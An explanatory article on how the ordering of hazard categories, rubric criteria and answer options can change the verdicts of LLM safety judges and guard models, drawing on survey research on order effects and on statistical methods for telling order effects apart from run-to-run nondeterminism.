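# Order effects in how language models apply hazard checklists and rubrics

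## What is a hazard checklist for a language model, and where does order enter?

A hazard checklist is a list of kinds of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm, that a language model checks a piece of text against. Each kind of harm is called a hazard category. A language model is a program that takes in written text, called the prompt, and continues it. To screen messages automatically, a company puts its checklist and a message into a prompt and asks the model whether the message falls under any of the categories. A taxonomy prompt is any prompt that lists hazard categories or policy rules and asks the model to judge text against them. The model's overall answer, usually "safe" or "unsafe", is called the verdict.

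The order of most hazard lists means nothing. Privacy could come before or after weapons, so shuffling the list should not change any verdict. An order effect is any change in answers that comes from reordering material whose meaning does not depend on order. Survey researchers know that people's answers can shift with the order of the questions, and language models' answers might too. Few studies have tested hazard lists directly, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as multiple-choice questions. Published prompt templates show where order can enter, but not how much it matters.

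A language model that grades or classifies text is called a judge. Some judges are guard models, which developers train specifically to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Others are general-purpose models, such as those behind ordinary chatbots, that are prompted to do the job. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, for instance, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) at the music company Spotify had the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini sort users' playlist requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. General-purpose judges also grade quality, using a prompt that contains a rubric. A rubric is a written scoring guide with one or more criteria, such as coherence or relevance, and often a description of each score level. Results on rubrics bear on hazard lists because in both cases a judge applies a written list to a text, whether to assess its quality or to decide if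 it is harmful.

### The parts of a taxonomy prompt

The format goes back to Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta released in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: numbered categories with descriptions of what is and is not acceptable, a statement of whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation, and the output format. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question gets "safe", while the reply gets "unsafe" and, on a second line, the label for criminal planning.

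Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a guard model that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in June 2026, keeps much the same layout. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) print the full template in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. The template opens with an instruction to determine whether the user's input is safe, whether the assistant's response is safe, and which categories any unsafe text falls into. The instruction also asks whether the response is a refusal, although the output format has no line for that answer. A list of 24 categories follows, from "S1: Violence" to "S24: Economic Harm", without definitions. The conversation comes next, enclosed by beginning and end markers. The template then specifies the output format, with one line for the user's input, one for the response if there is one, and one for the violated categories. Two switches at the end control whether the model names categories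 and whether it writes out its reasoning.

The template doesn't rank these 24 categories, which seem to be listed mostly in the order they were added. The first twelve are the core categories that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) defined in *AEGIS2.0* for an earlier NVIDIA dataset. "Needs Caution" and "Other" come next, followed by nine finer categories that the same team drew from annotators' free-text notes. Singh and colleagues added the last category, economic harm.

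Some categories on the list also overlap. "Criminal Planning/Confessions" is third and "Illegal Activity" is twenty-second, and a question about how to steal money seems to fit both. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the model's public documentation, gives only "Illegal Activity" as the expected answer to such a question. Ghosh and colleagues allow a text to have several categories, so the other label would hardly be a mistake. When two labels fit about equally well, a small effect of position could determine which one the model gives.

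### From fixed taxonomies to supplied policies

Palla and colleagues describe how moderation worked before language models could follow written instructions. Experts wrote guidelines, human annotators used them to label thousands of examples, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier never received the guidelines, so their order could influence only the annotators. Llama Guard was an intermediate case, because its developers trained it on one taxonomy of six categories but users could put a different one in the prompt.

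Newer guard models are designed for users to supply their own policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the models interpret "a developer-provided policy at inference time", meaning when the model is used. Nemotron's template accepts either a custom list of categories in place of the default 24 or a free-form policy that also replaces the opening instruction. NVIDIA gives the example of a question about supplements for lowering cholesterol, which is unsafe under the default list but safe under a sample policy that allows general health advice. The feature is meant to produce this change in verdict, because the two policies differ in content.

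Supplied policies can be long. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduced a guard model for user-written rules, covers policies of 1 to more than 40 rules, and the general-purpose model Qwen3 became less accurate as the number of rules grew. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on policies of 1 to 100 rules.

With a fixed taxonomy, a developer could choose one order and test it. Now every deployer chooses an order, many probably without realizing it. Nobody can test every order, since the number of possible orders rises from 24 for four categories to about 6 × 10²³ for Nemotron's 24 categories.

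Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss the consequences of a change in order. Palla and colleagues wrote several versions of one policy with nearly the same meaning. A version with altered punctuation and one with shorter wording had almost identical average accuracies (0.7890 and 0.7897), yet they produced different predictions for some of the same requests. These edits changed style but not order, so the result is only indirect evidence about order.

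### Reading and writing in sequence

Language models handle text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

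P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Feng and colleagues define their guard model's output in this form. The prompt x is a sequence, so putting the same categories in a different order makes a different x, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the probabilities stay the same. The later factors also depend on the earlier answers, so what the model writes first becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

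Position bias is an order effect in which an item gains or loses because of its place in the list. An advantage for items near the start is called primacy, and an advantage for items near the end is called recency. The direction varies between models. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six language-model judges the same rubrics and found that some favoured the score level printed first and others the one printed last. Carryover is a different kind of order effect, in which the answer to one item changes the answer to a later one.

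### Three places where order can vary

Take an invented list of four hazard categories:

- A. Violence: help with hurting or threatening someone.
- B. Harassment: help with stalking or intimidating someone.
- C. Privacy: help with uncovering someone's personal information without consent.
- D. Property crime: help with theft, break-ins or damage.

The message to judge is: "My ex has blocked me and still has my guitar. How do I find out when she's at work, so I can use my old key and get it back?" Violence does not apply, but each of the other three might, because the sender wants to track someone who has cut off contact, learn her schedule, and enter her home without asking. A lenient moderator could also call the message safe, because the guitar belongs to the sender.

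The order of the categories in the prompt can vary. In a made-up example, a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.52 when the list runs from A to D and 0.47 when it runs from D to A. With a cut-off at 0.5, the verdict flips. The same shift of 0.05 would not change the verdict on a request for help with poisoning a neighbour, where the probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.94. An order effect on verdicts should therefore show up mainly in borderline messages, and a test set full of obvious cases could hide it. Even when the verdict stays the same, the category that the judge names might change, for example from Privacy to Property crime.

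Labels complicate the comparison. If Privacy moves to the top of the list, it can keep its letter C or take the letter A. If it takes the letter A, both its position and its label change, so a judge's bias toward the letter A would look like a bias toward first place. Feng and colleagues vary rule order and rule identifiers separately in their training data.

A judge that receives one category at a time has no list to reorder. Ghosh and colleagues describe Google's ShieldGemma as a guard model of this type, which needs several runs to cover several categories. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared showing models the whole policy with showing them one target rule at a time, using 3,000 policies. It scored how closely each model recovered the true set of violated rules, averaged over four levels of strictness. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model rose from 23.6% with the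 whole policy to 52.4% with one rule at a time, while the general-purpose GPT-5.5 rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. Long policies are hard for some guard models, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difficulty comes from order, because the one-rule version also gathered the relevant context for the model in advance.

The order of the answers can vary too. A prompt might require a yes or no for each category and then a verdict. Once the judge has written "yes" for Harassment, the question about work hours looks like stalking, and a "yes" for Privacy becomes more likely. If the judge had started with Property crime and written "no" because the guitar belongs to the sender, the rest of the message might have seemed milder. This carryover can also run from the verdict to the reasons when the format puts the verdict first. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a guard model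 developed at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team saw a risk that reasoning written after an opening "safe" or "unsafe" could justify that word instead of checking the policy afresh, and changed the model's training to weaken the link.

The answers need not follow the order of the list. A prompt can list the categories from A to D and request answers from D to A. In practice the two orders tend to match, and an experiment that reverses both at once cannot show which one affected the results.

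Finally, the options for a single answer have an order. The prompt can offer "safe or unsafe" or "unsafe or safe". If it asks for a severity rating of the guitar message, it can list the levels from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe) or from 3 to 0. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) uses both orders: the general template describes violating content, labelled 1, before safe content, labelled 0, while the sample instruction for binary answers defines 0 first. For rubrics, Xu and colleagues distinguish the order of the score levels within one criterion from the order of the criteria when a prompt scores several. Reordering the criteria is more like reordering hazard categories. Severity levels have a natural order, and a scrambled scale (2, 0, 3, 1) may be harder to follow. Reversing the scale avoids that problem because it keeps the levels in sequence while moving all of them except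 a middle one.

### When order carries meaning

Some policies make order matter on purpose, so a changed answer may be correct. The clearest case is an instruction to report the first rule violated. The SingGuard Team used such a procedure to write training examples. A model went through the active rules one by one and took the label from the first rule that applied. Suppose a judge finds that the guitar message violates both Harassment and Privacy. It should report Harassment under the original list, but Privacy if that rule moves to the top. The verdict should be "unsafe" both times, so a change in the verdict would still be an order effect.

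Order can also be just a convention for how the model reports violations. Feng and colleagues require their guard model to name violated rules in the order the policy lists them. In training, an exact answer earns a reward of 1, and the right set of rules in the wrong order earns a base reward between 0.8 and 0.95. A wrong set always earns less.

A policy can state priorities in words. OpenAI advises policy writers to state which policy takes precedence in a conflict. Zhang and colleagues include exception rules, which can waive another rule in particular circumstances. Such a rule means the same thing wherever it appears, so moving it should not change the result. Judges still apply such rules less accurately. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of violations in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked them.

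A rule's wording can accidentally make its meaning depend on its position in a list. Llama Guard's taxonomy reserves Criminal Planning for content that does not violate "any of the other harm types above". The category comes last in the published taxonomy, so "above" covers all the others. If it came first, "above" would refer to nothing. Replacing "above" with "in this list" would remove the dependence on position.

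Order effects are harder to identify when the order of a list implies a priority that nobody wrote down. A policy team may list the gravest harms first and expect readers to infer that these matter most, and a judge that gives extra weight to the top of the list is arguably interpreting it as intended. Stating the priority as a rule resolves this. If the guitar policy says that Harassment takes precedence over Property crime whenever both apply, and each definition makes sense on its own, then the order of the four categories conveys no further information, and any change in the judge's verdicts that results from shuffling them is an order effect.

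## How does the order of items change people's survey answers?

Survey researchers have tested for decades whether changing the order of questions or answer options changes people's answers. The shift is sometimes more than ten percentage points and sometimes close to zero. Some shifts occur because an earlier question affects how people answer a later one. In other cases, people seem to make little effort and settle for an early answer that is good enough, or they get tired and treat later items less carefully. All the evidence in this section comes from people, so it applies to language models only indirectly.

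### The order of questions

The standard test for order effects is the split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask both the same questions in different orders. Because the groups are random, they should hold the same opinions on average, so any difference in their answers too large to be luck must come from the order.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who reported many such experiments in a 1981 book, concluded that order effects can be very large but are hard to predict. They also noted that an earlier question's effect sometimes depends on how the person answered it, despite the common assumption that asking it is enough. The same distinction applies to a hazard checklist, where a judge may have answered an earlier category or only read it.

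In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked half of about 1,000 respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. The other half got the questions in reverse order. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) report in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* that 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore when each man was asked about first, a gap of 18 points. When each was asked about second, the figures were 57% and 60%, a gap of 3 points.

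Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, sorted such results into four patterns. In a consistency effect, the two results move closer together when each question comes second, as they did for Clinton and Gore. In a contrast effect, they move apart. An additive effect raises both results, and a subtractive effect lowers both. Moore illustrated each pattern with a Gallup poll. Wang and Busemeyer give the figures only for people who answered yes or no, so their Clinton and Gore percentages are slightly higher than those above.

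| Pattern | Question | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Bill Clinton honest? | 53% | 59% |
| Consistency | Is Al Gore honest? | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 48% | 41% |
| Contrast | Is Bob Dole honest? | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? | 42% | 54% |
| Additive | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46% | 56% |
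| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66% | 54% |
| Subtractive | Should Joe Jackson be eligible? | 48% | 36% |

Chance could explain some of these differences. About 500 people answered in each order, and two random groups of that size can easily differ by six points by chance. Clinton's rise of five points and Dole's rise of three are within that range, and Gingrich's fall of seven is on the edge of it. Gore's fall of nine points and the shifts of ten to thirteen points in the last four rows are clearly outside it. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, which discusses the same polls, treats all the differences as too large for chance because of the group sizes, which seems too strong.

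All four patterns look like carryover, but the earlier question seems to work differently in each. Moore explains the Clinton and Gore result by saying that people saw the two men as similar, so their opinion of one affected their opinion of the other. CBS News uses abortion polls as an example of subtraction. People who have just accepted abortion in specific circumstances are less willing to say they approve of it in general, perhaps because they take the general question to cover only the remaining cases. Similarly, when hazard categories overlap, a reviewer who has marked a message as harassment may feel the harm is already recorded and leave the privacy box empty.

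In the baseball poll, Gallup introduced each question with a sentence about why the player was ineligible: Rose had gambled on baseball, and Jackson had taken money from gamblers. Reversing the questions also reversed this background information, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Hazard lists with long category definitions have the same problem, because moving a category also moves its definition and everything that definition brings to mind.

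*Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) retested two classic order effects in 12 countries with 25,640 respondents, and both occurred again. One was a subtraction or contrast effect. The other came from a norm of even-handedness, under which people who have just granted something to their own side feel bound to grant it to the other. The study also proposes conditions that each effect needs. But when Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, the order made no detectable difference. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, note that order may have a weaker effect when people see the questions on a page than when an interviewer reads them aloud.

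### A regularity in the answers

Although the direction of an order effect is hard to predict, one feature of it is surprisingly regular. Wang and Busemeyer predicted that the chance of giving different answers to two yes-or-no questions should be the same in both orders. They call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". For questions A and B,

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes).

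The left side comes from people who answered A first, and the right side from people who answered B first. The Clinton and Gore poll fits closely:

| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |
| Different answers (sum of the middle rows) | 0.2214 | 0.2246 |

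People were more favourable to the pair when Gore came first. The share who trusted both men was seven percentage points higher than in the other order, and the share who trusted neither was almost eight points lower. The share who trusted only one of them hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

Wang and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 72 datasets: 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and two laboratory experiments. The news service Inside Science reports that four of the surveys came from Gallup and 66 from the Pew Research Center. The results strongly supported the equality. If the equality holds, any fall in one kind of mixed answer must match a rise in the other, so the two changes should have a correlation of −1 across surveys, apart from sampling noise. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report a correlation of −0.82 for the 70 surveys. The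 equality assumes that nothing else comes between the questions. The baseball poll, with its background sentences, violates the equality badly, with a share of mixed answers of 0.34 in one order and 0.19 in the other.

The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum theory, although its proponents don't assume the brain is a quantum computer. They represent a person's belief as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. Answering a question turns the arrow to the direction of the chosen answer, and the next question starts from there, so order matters. In the simplest version, the "yes" directions for the two questions are an angle θ apart. Someone who has just answered one question gives the opposite answer to the other with probability sin²θ. That probability is the same whichever question came first, so the total share of mixed answers doesn't depend on the order.

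A much more ordinary process can produce the same equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, imagines that people simply repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. Let a and b be the shares who say yes to A and to B when each comes first. The share of mixed answers is then

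(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b],

which stays the same when a and b trade places. There is still an order effect, because the yes share for B moves from b to b + r(a − b) when B comes second.

Real respondents don't follow this simple rule. For Clinton and Gore, r = 0.54 gives the right share of mixed answers, but it predicts that Clinton gains 12 points in second place and Gore loses 12. The real changes were a gain of 5 and a loss of 9. The rule also can't produce an additive effect, because one question's gain always equals the other's loss. Kang notes that a repetition model like this predicts larger order effects for questions whose results differ more, and that human data show almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04). Still, the example shows that satisfying the equality is not evidence of a quantum process in particular. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) also cites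 an argument by Costello and Watts that ordinary probability with some noise is enough to satisfy it. The equality is most useful as a regularity that any account of human carryover has to reproduce, and Kang has begun to test a language model against it.

### The order of answer options

The order of the answers within a single question can also matter, and the leading explanation is limited effort. In 1987 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin applied to surveys the idea of "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a solution that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. People reading a list consider the early options most carefully, think of reasons to choose them, and may stop at the first acceptable one, which produces primacy. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts their thinking about the previous one, and they have the most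 time to think about the final one, which produces recency.

The 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, tested the effect of order in a printed list. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. About two-thirds saw the standard card, and the rest saw the same list in reverse order. Good manners came first on the standard card, where 26% of people chose it, and last on the reversed card, where only 10% did. Honesty fell from 66% when it was third from the top to 48% when it was third from the bottom. The percentages for qualities near the middle changed much less.

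Two details support the limited-effort explanation. The effect was larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, who presumably found the task harder. It also nearly vanished when the same people then chose the three least important qualities, by which time they knew the list. But the survey didn't assign the cards purely at random, and people who got the standard card were better educated, so the exact sizes of the effects are less certain than the pattern.

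The evidence is broader for options that people hear. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments on two-option questions from Gallup's telephone surveys. Most of the effects they found were recency effects, in which people favoured the option they heard last. These occurred mainly when the question or its options were hard to understand, and this difficulty had the most effect on people with the least education.

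Order effects also appear in elections, where the choices have real consequences. Candidates listed first on a ballot often gain a small but statistically significant advantage, especially in nonpartisan contests and others where voters know little about the candidates. Limited effort is again a plausible cause, since voters without a firm preference may take the first name that seems acceptable.

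Order effects are usually smaller than the large shifts in the General Social Survey. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, compared how often people chose the first and last items in lists from 21 online Pew Research Center surveys. In 40 questions that let people tick as many items as they liked, people chose the first item an average of 3 percentage points more often than the last. In 25 questions that required a yes or no for every item, the average difference was zero. Individual questions varied widely. When people ticked personality traits that described them, 57% chose whichever trait came first and 42% chose whichever came last.

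### Ticking what applies or answering every item

Hazard checklists usually allow several categories to apply, so the closest survey question is "check all that apply". A taxonomy prompt that asks only for the violated categories resembles this format, while one that requires a yes or no for each category resembles what survey researchers call forced choice. People often answer the two formats differently, even though both seem to ask for the same information.

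Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, randomly assigned students at Washington State University to a check-all or a forced-choice format. The questions asked, for example, which campus services they used and which sports they followed. In 16 comparisons from two web surveys and one paper survey, students marked an average of 4.1 options when they ticked boxes and 5.0 when they had to answer every item. Fifteen of the 16 differences were statistically significant. Forced choice also took about two and a half times as long, and the extra clicks on "no" don't seem to explain all of the added time.

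Smyth and colleagues think that students answering tick-box questions stopped looking once they had found a few options that applied. Students who took longer than average over a question marked 5.6 options, while the faster ones marked 3.7. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one, because students also take longer when more options apply to them. The position of the ticks is better evidence, because options in the first three places had a significant advantage over those in the last three in eight of ten tests among the faster students, but in only one among the slower students.

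Another possibility is that forced choice makes people say yes too readily. To check, Smyth and colleagues added a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of the questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have drawn answers away from yes, but it didn't.

Lau and Kennedy ran a larger experiment with 4,581 American adults, who reported whether they or their families had suffered various misfortunes. Forced choice raised the reported rates of all 12 items, by 8 points on average. For example, 52% said a mechanic or home repairer had overcharged them when they had to answer yes or no, compared with 36% when they ticked boxes. The ranking of the misfortunes stayed almost the same. Lau and Kennedy consider the higher figures more accurate, because people are more likely to hide an embarrassing experience than to invent one. In moderation, higher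 rates aren't necessarily more accurate, because a moderator who says yes more often may catch more harm or flag more harmless messages. The only way to find out which is to check the answers against careful labels.

Their experiment gives less support to the idea that forced choice removes primacy. For misfortunes in the family, the advantage of the first item over the last was 6.6 points with tick boxes and 6.4 with forced choice. For personal traits, it was 14.4 points with tick boxes and slightly negative with forced choice. Political traits showed almost no effect in either format. Layout also seems to matter. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* found no difference in how many items people selected when both formats appeared as grids, but people selected more when each yes-or-no question stood alone. Considering each item separately may change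 the answers more than the words "yes" and "no" do.

People also sometimes give answers they know are wrong to save effort, for example by answering "no" when a "yes" would lead to more questions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites studies led by Frauke Kreuter, Roger Tourangeau and Stephanie Eckman as evidence that respondents give incorrect answers to shorten a survey. The same could happen on a moderation form that requires a quotation and a severity rating after each "yes". Reviewers would soon learn that "no" is quicker, so wrong "no" answers would be most common in categories further down the list. Asking all the yes-or-no questions before any of the follow-ups should help, because people then answer them before learning that a "yes" means more work.

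### Rating several qualities at once

A rubric requires several judgments of one text, and people find it hard to keep them separate. In a halo effect, an overall impression or one striking quality influences the ratings of everything else. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, looked for this effect among paid online workers in Japan. The workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task covered one criterion in one condition and all five in the other.

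The average ratings barely changed, but ratings of the same text became more alike when workers rated all five criteria together. The variance across criteria, a measure of how far one worker's ratings of one text differ from each other, fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles. Ito and Kashima interpret this as a halo effect. With several thousand sets of ratings, chance can't explain the difference, but a halo effect may not explain all of it. Workers gave the separate ratings on different days, so their standards may have changed. Ratings also became more alike across different texts, with more 3s and 4s, so some workers may have become more cautious when they had five scores to give.

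Ito and Kashima shuffled the criteria to avoid favouring any position, so their result is about rating criteria together, not about order itself. But it shows one way order can matter, because if one judgment influences the next, the criterion a rater considers first could influence all the others.

### Labelling hate speech

Labeling harmful text is the closest human parallel to applying a hazard checklist. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 Americans to decide whether each of 3,000 tweets contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. A tweet could contain both. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task and collected three labels per tweet in each version, almost 45,000 in all.

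| Version of the task | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick what applies | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

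The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as research on tick boxes predicts. Splitting the questions over two screens raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by about seven percentage points. This layout effect was larger than any order effect in the experiment.

When annotators answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next, order mattered little. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech was 1.4 percentage points lower when that question came second, a statistically significant difference, and the share labelled as offensive language stayed about the same. Carryover is a more likely cause than fatigue, since someone who has just called a tweet offensive may see less need to call it hateful as well. Fatigue is unlikely because annotators in both versions worked through the tweets at the same pace. An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues,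 whose figures Kern and colleagues report, found a much larger effect in the same direction. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

The last two versions point to a different cause. In these, annotators answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then returned to the same tweets to answer the other. They applied each label less often in the second round, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have worked less carefully in the second round, but carryover from the first round could produce the same drop. A steady decline within each round would be better evidence of fatigue.

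Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) later used the same labels as a human benchmark in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. Across the five versions given to people, the standard deviation of the percentages was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For language models, it was 5.6 to 5.7 points across 12 versions. These figures combine the effects of order and layout, and the versions differed between people and models, so they don't show that models are more sensitive to order than people are.

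The order in which people consider questions can also affect a classifier trained on their labels. Kern and colleagues trained the language model BERT separately on labels from each of five versions of a labeling task, then tested it on labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on tweets with and without the label. For hate speech, it was 0.704 when the annotators had considered hate speech first for each tweet and 0.681 when they had considered it second. For offensive language, the difference was smaller, with 0.802 when the annotators had considered offensive language first and 0.792 when they had considered it second.

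## How can an order effect be told apart from chance variation?

Survey researchers usually test an order effect on two groups of people, because someone who has just answered a question can't answer it afresh. A language model has no memory of earlier runs unless someone puts them in the prompt, so researchers can have the same judge assess the same text under both orders. This removes the random differences between groups that made some of the Gallup results hard to interpret. But a judge's verdict can also change even when the prompt stays the same, and researchers who ignore this will mistake some chance variation for an order effect. The measured rates below come from judges of several kinds of text, only some of them about safety, and the worked examples are invented.

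### Why identical prompts can give different verdicts

A setting called temperature controls how a model picks each token. At temperature 1 the model draws at random according to its probabilities, so a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.52 would give different verdicts in about half of all pairs of runs. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which should make the verdict the same every time, though in practice it sometimes varies.

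*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

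Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

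Such tiny differences can change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's predictions for texts processed alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 predictions, 62 changed, all among the 4% in which the top two candidates were closest. A judge's verdicts should therefore vary by chance mostly on borderline texts, where order effects should also be most visible. When a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, there are many more near-ties, and one changed word early on can lead to a different verdict.

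The effect of batching also depended on the length of the text. Batching changed nothing at 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 slightly altered more than half of the predictions, while batches of 32 altered none. A researcher who reruns the original prompts when the server is quiet and tests the reordered ones when it is busy could therefore underestimate chance variation. Sending both kinds of prompt in one random sequence avoids this problem.

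### Flip rates and the rerun baseline

The flip rate is the share of texts whose verdict changes between two versions of a prompt. The rerun baseline is the flip rate when the identical prompt runs again. Subtracting one from the other gives the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate under reordering − rerun baseline.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) applies this formula to reworded safety policies, and the formula works the same way for reordered ones.

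Suppose a judge labels 1,000 texts. Rerunning the same prompts flips 50 verdicts (5%), while reversing the hazard list flips 120 (12%), so the excess flip rate is 7 percentage points. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 9.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Baseline flip rates vary a lot between judges. At temperature 0, Weng and colleagues measured 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. A flip rate of 7% under reordering would therefore be nearly all order effect for Claude Haiku 4.5, but nearly all chance for GPT-5.4-mini. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged the same material five times at temperature 0, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%.

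The baseline also depends on the texts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and measured test-retest reliability, which is how well a judge's repeated verdicts agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Across 16 judges, it averaged 0.943 on a set of everyday chatbot questions and 0.911 on a harder set. Reruns should therefore use the same texts as the reordering test. Norman and colleagues advise at least three runs with caching switched off, because a server that returns a stored answer makes the judge look perfectly stable.

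Weng and colleagues calculate that, with a baseline of 5%, a study needs about 185 texts for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 points, and about 477 for the same chance of detecting an excess of 3 points. Their formula treats the baseline as known, so a study that has to estimate it may need more texts. They use the bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval, repeatedly drawing random samples of whole texts from their data and recalculating the excess each time. Drawing whole texts keeps together all the verdicts on one text, which tend to resemble each other.

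Subtracting the disagreement rate between runs of the same order from the rate between runs of different orders can hide a real effect on texts whose verdicts already vary. Suppose a judge calls a text unsafe in 60% of runs under the original order and 80% under the reversed one. Two runs of the original order disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while one run of each order disagree 44% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4). The difference is −4 points, even though reversing the list raised the rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 20 points.

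Rerunning the reversed prompt as well corrects this. Its runs disagree 32% of the time, so the average baseline for the two orders is 40% and the excess becomes +4 points. In general, if p and q are the probabilities of "unsafe" under the two orders, the excess over the average baseline is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²,

which is never negative. With the simple formula, a result near or below zero is only weak evidence that order has no effect. For a judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

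### Which way the verdicts move

The flip rate counts changes in both directions together. To find out whether the judge became stricter, researchers have to count the two directions separately. Suppose the 120 flips in the example are divided like this:

| | Reversed list: unsafe | Reversed list: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original list: unsafe | 270 | 30 |
| Original list: safe | 90 | 610 |

Reversing the list moved 90 texts from safe to unsafe and 30 the other way. The judge flagged 300 texts with the original list and 360 with the reversed one, so the flagged share rose from 30% to 36%.

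McNemar's test checks whether such a shift is larger than chance would produce. If the order had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 60 of the 120 should go each way. The test statistic is

(90 − 30)² / (90 + 30) = 30.

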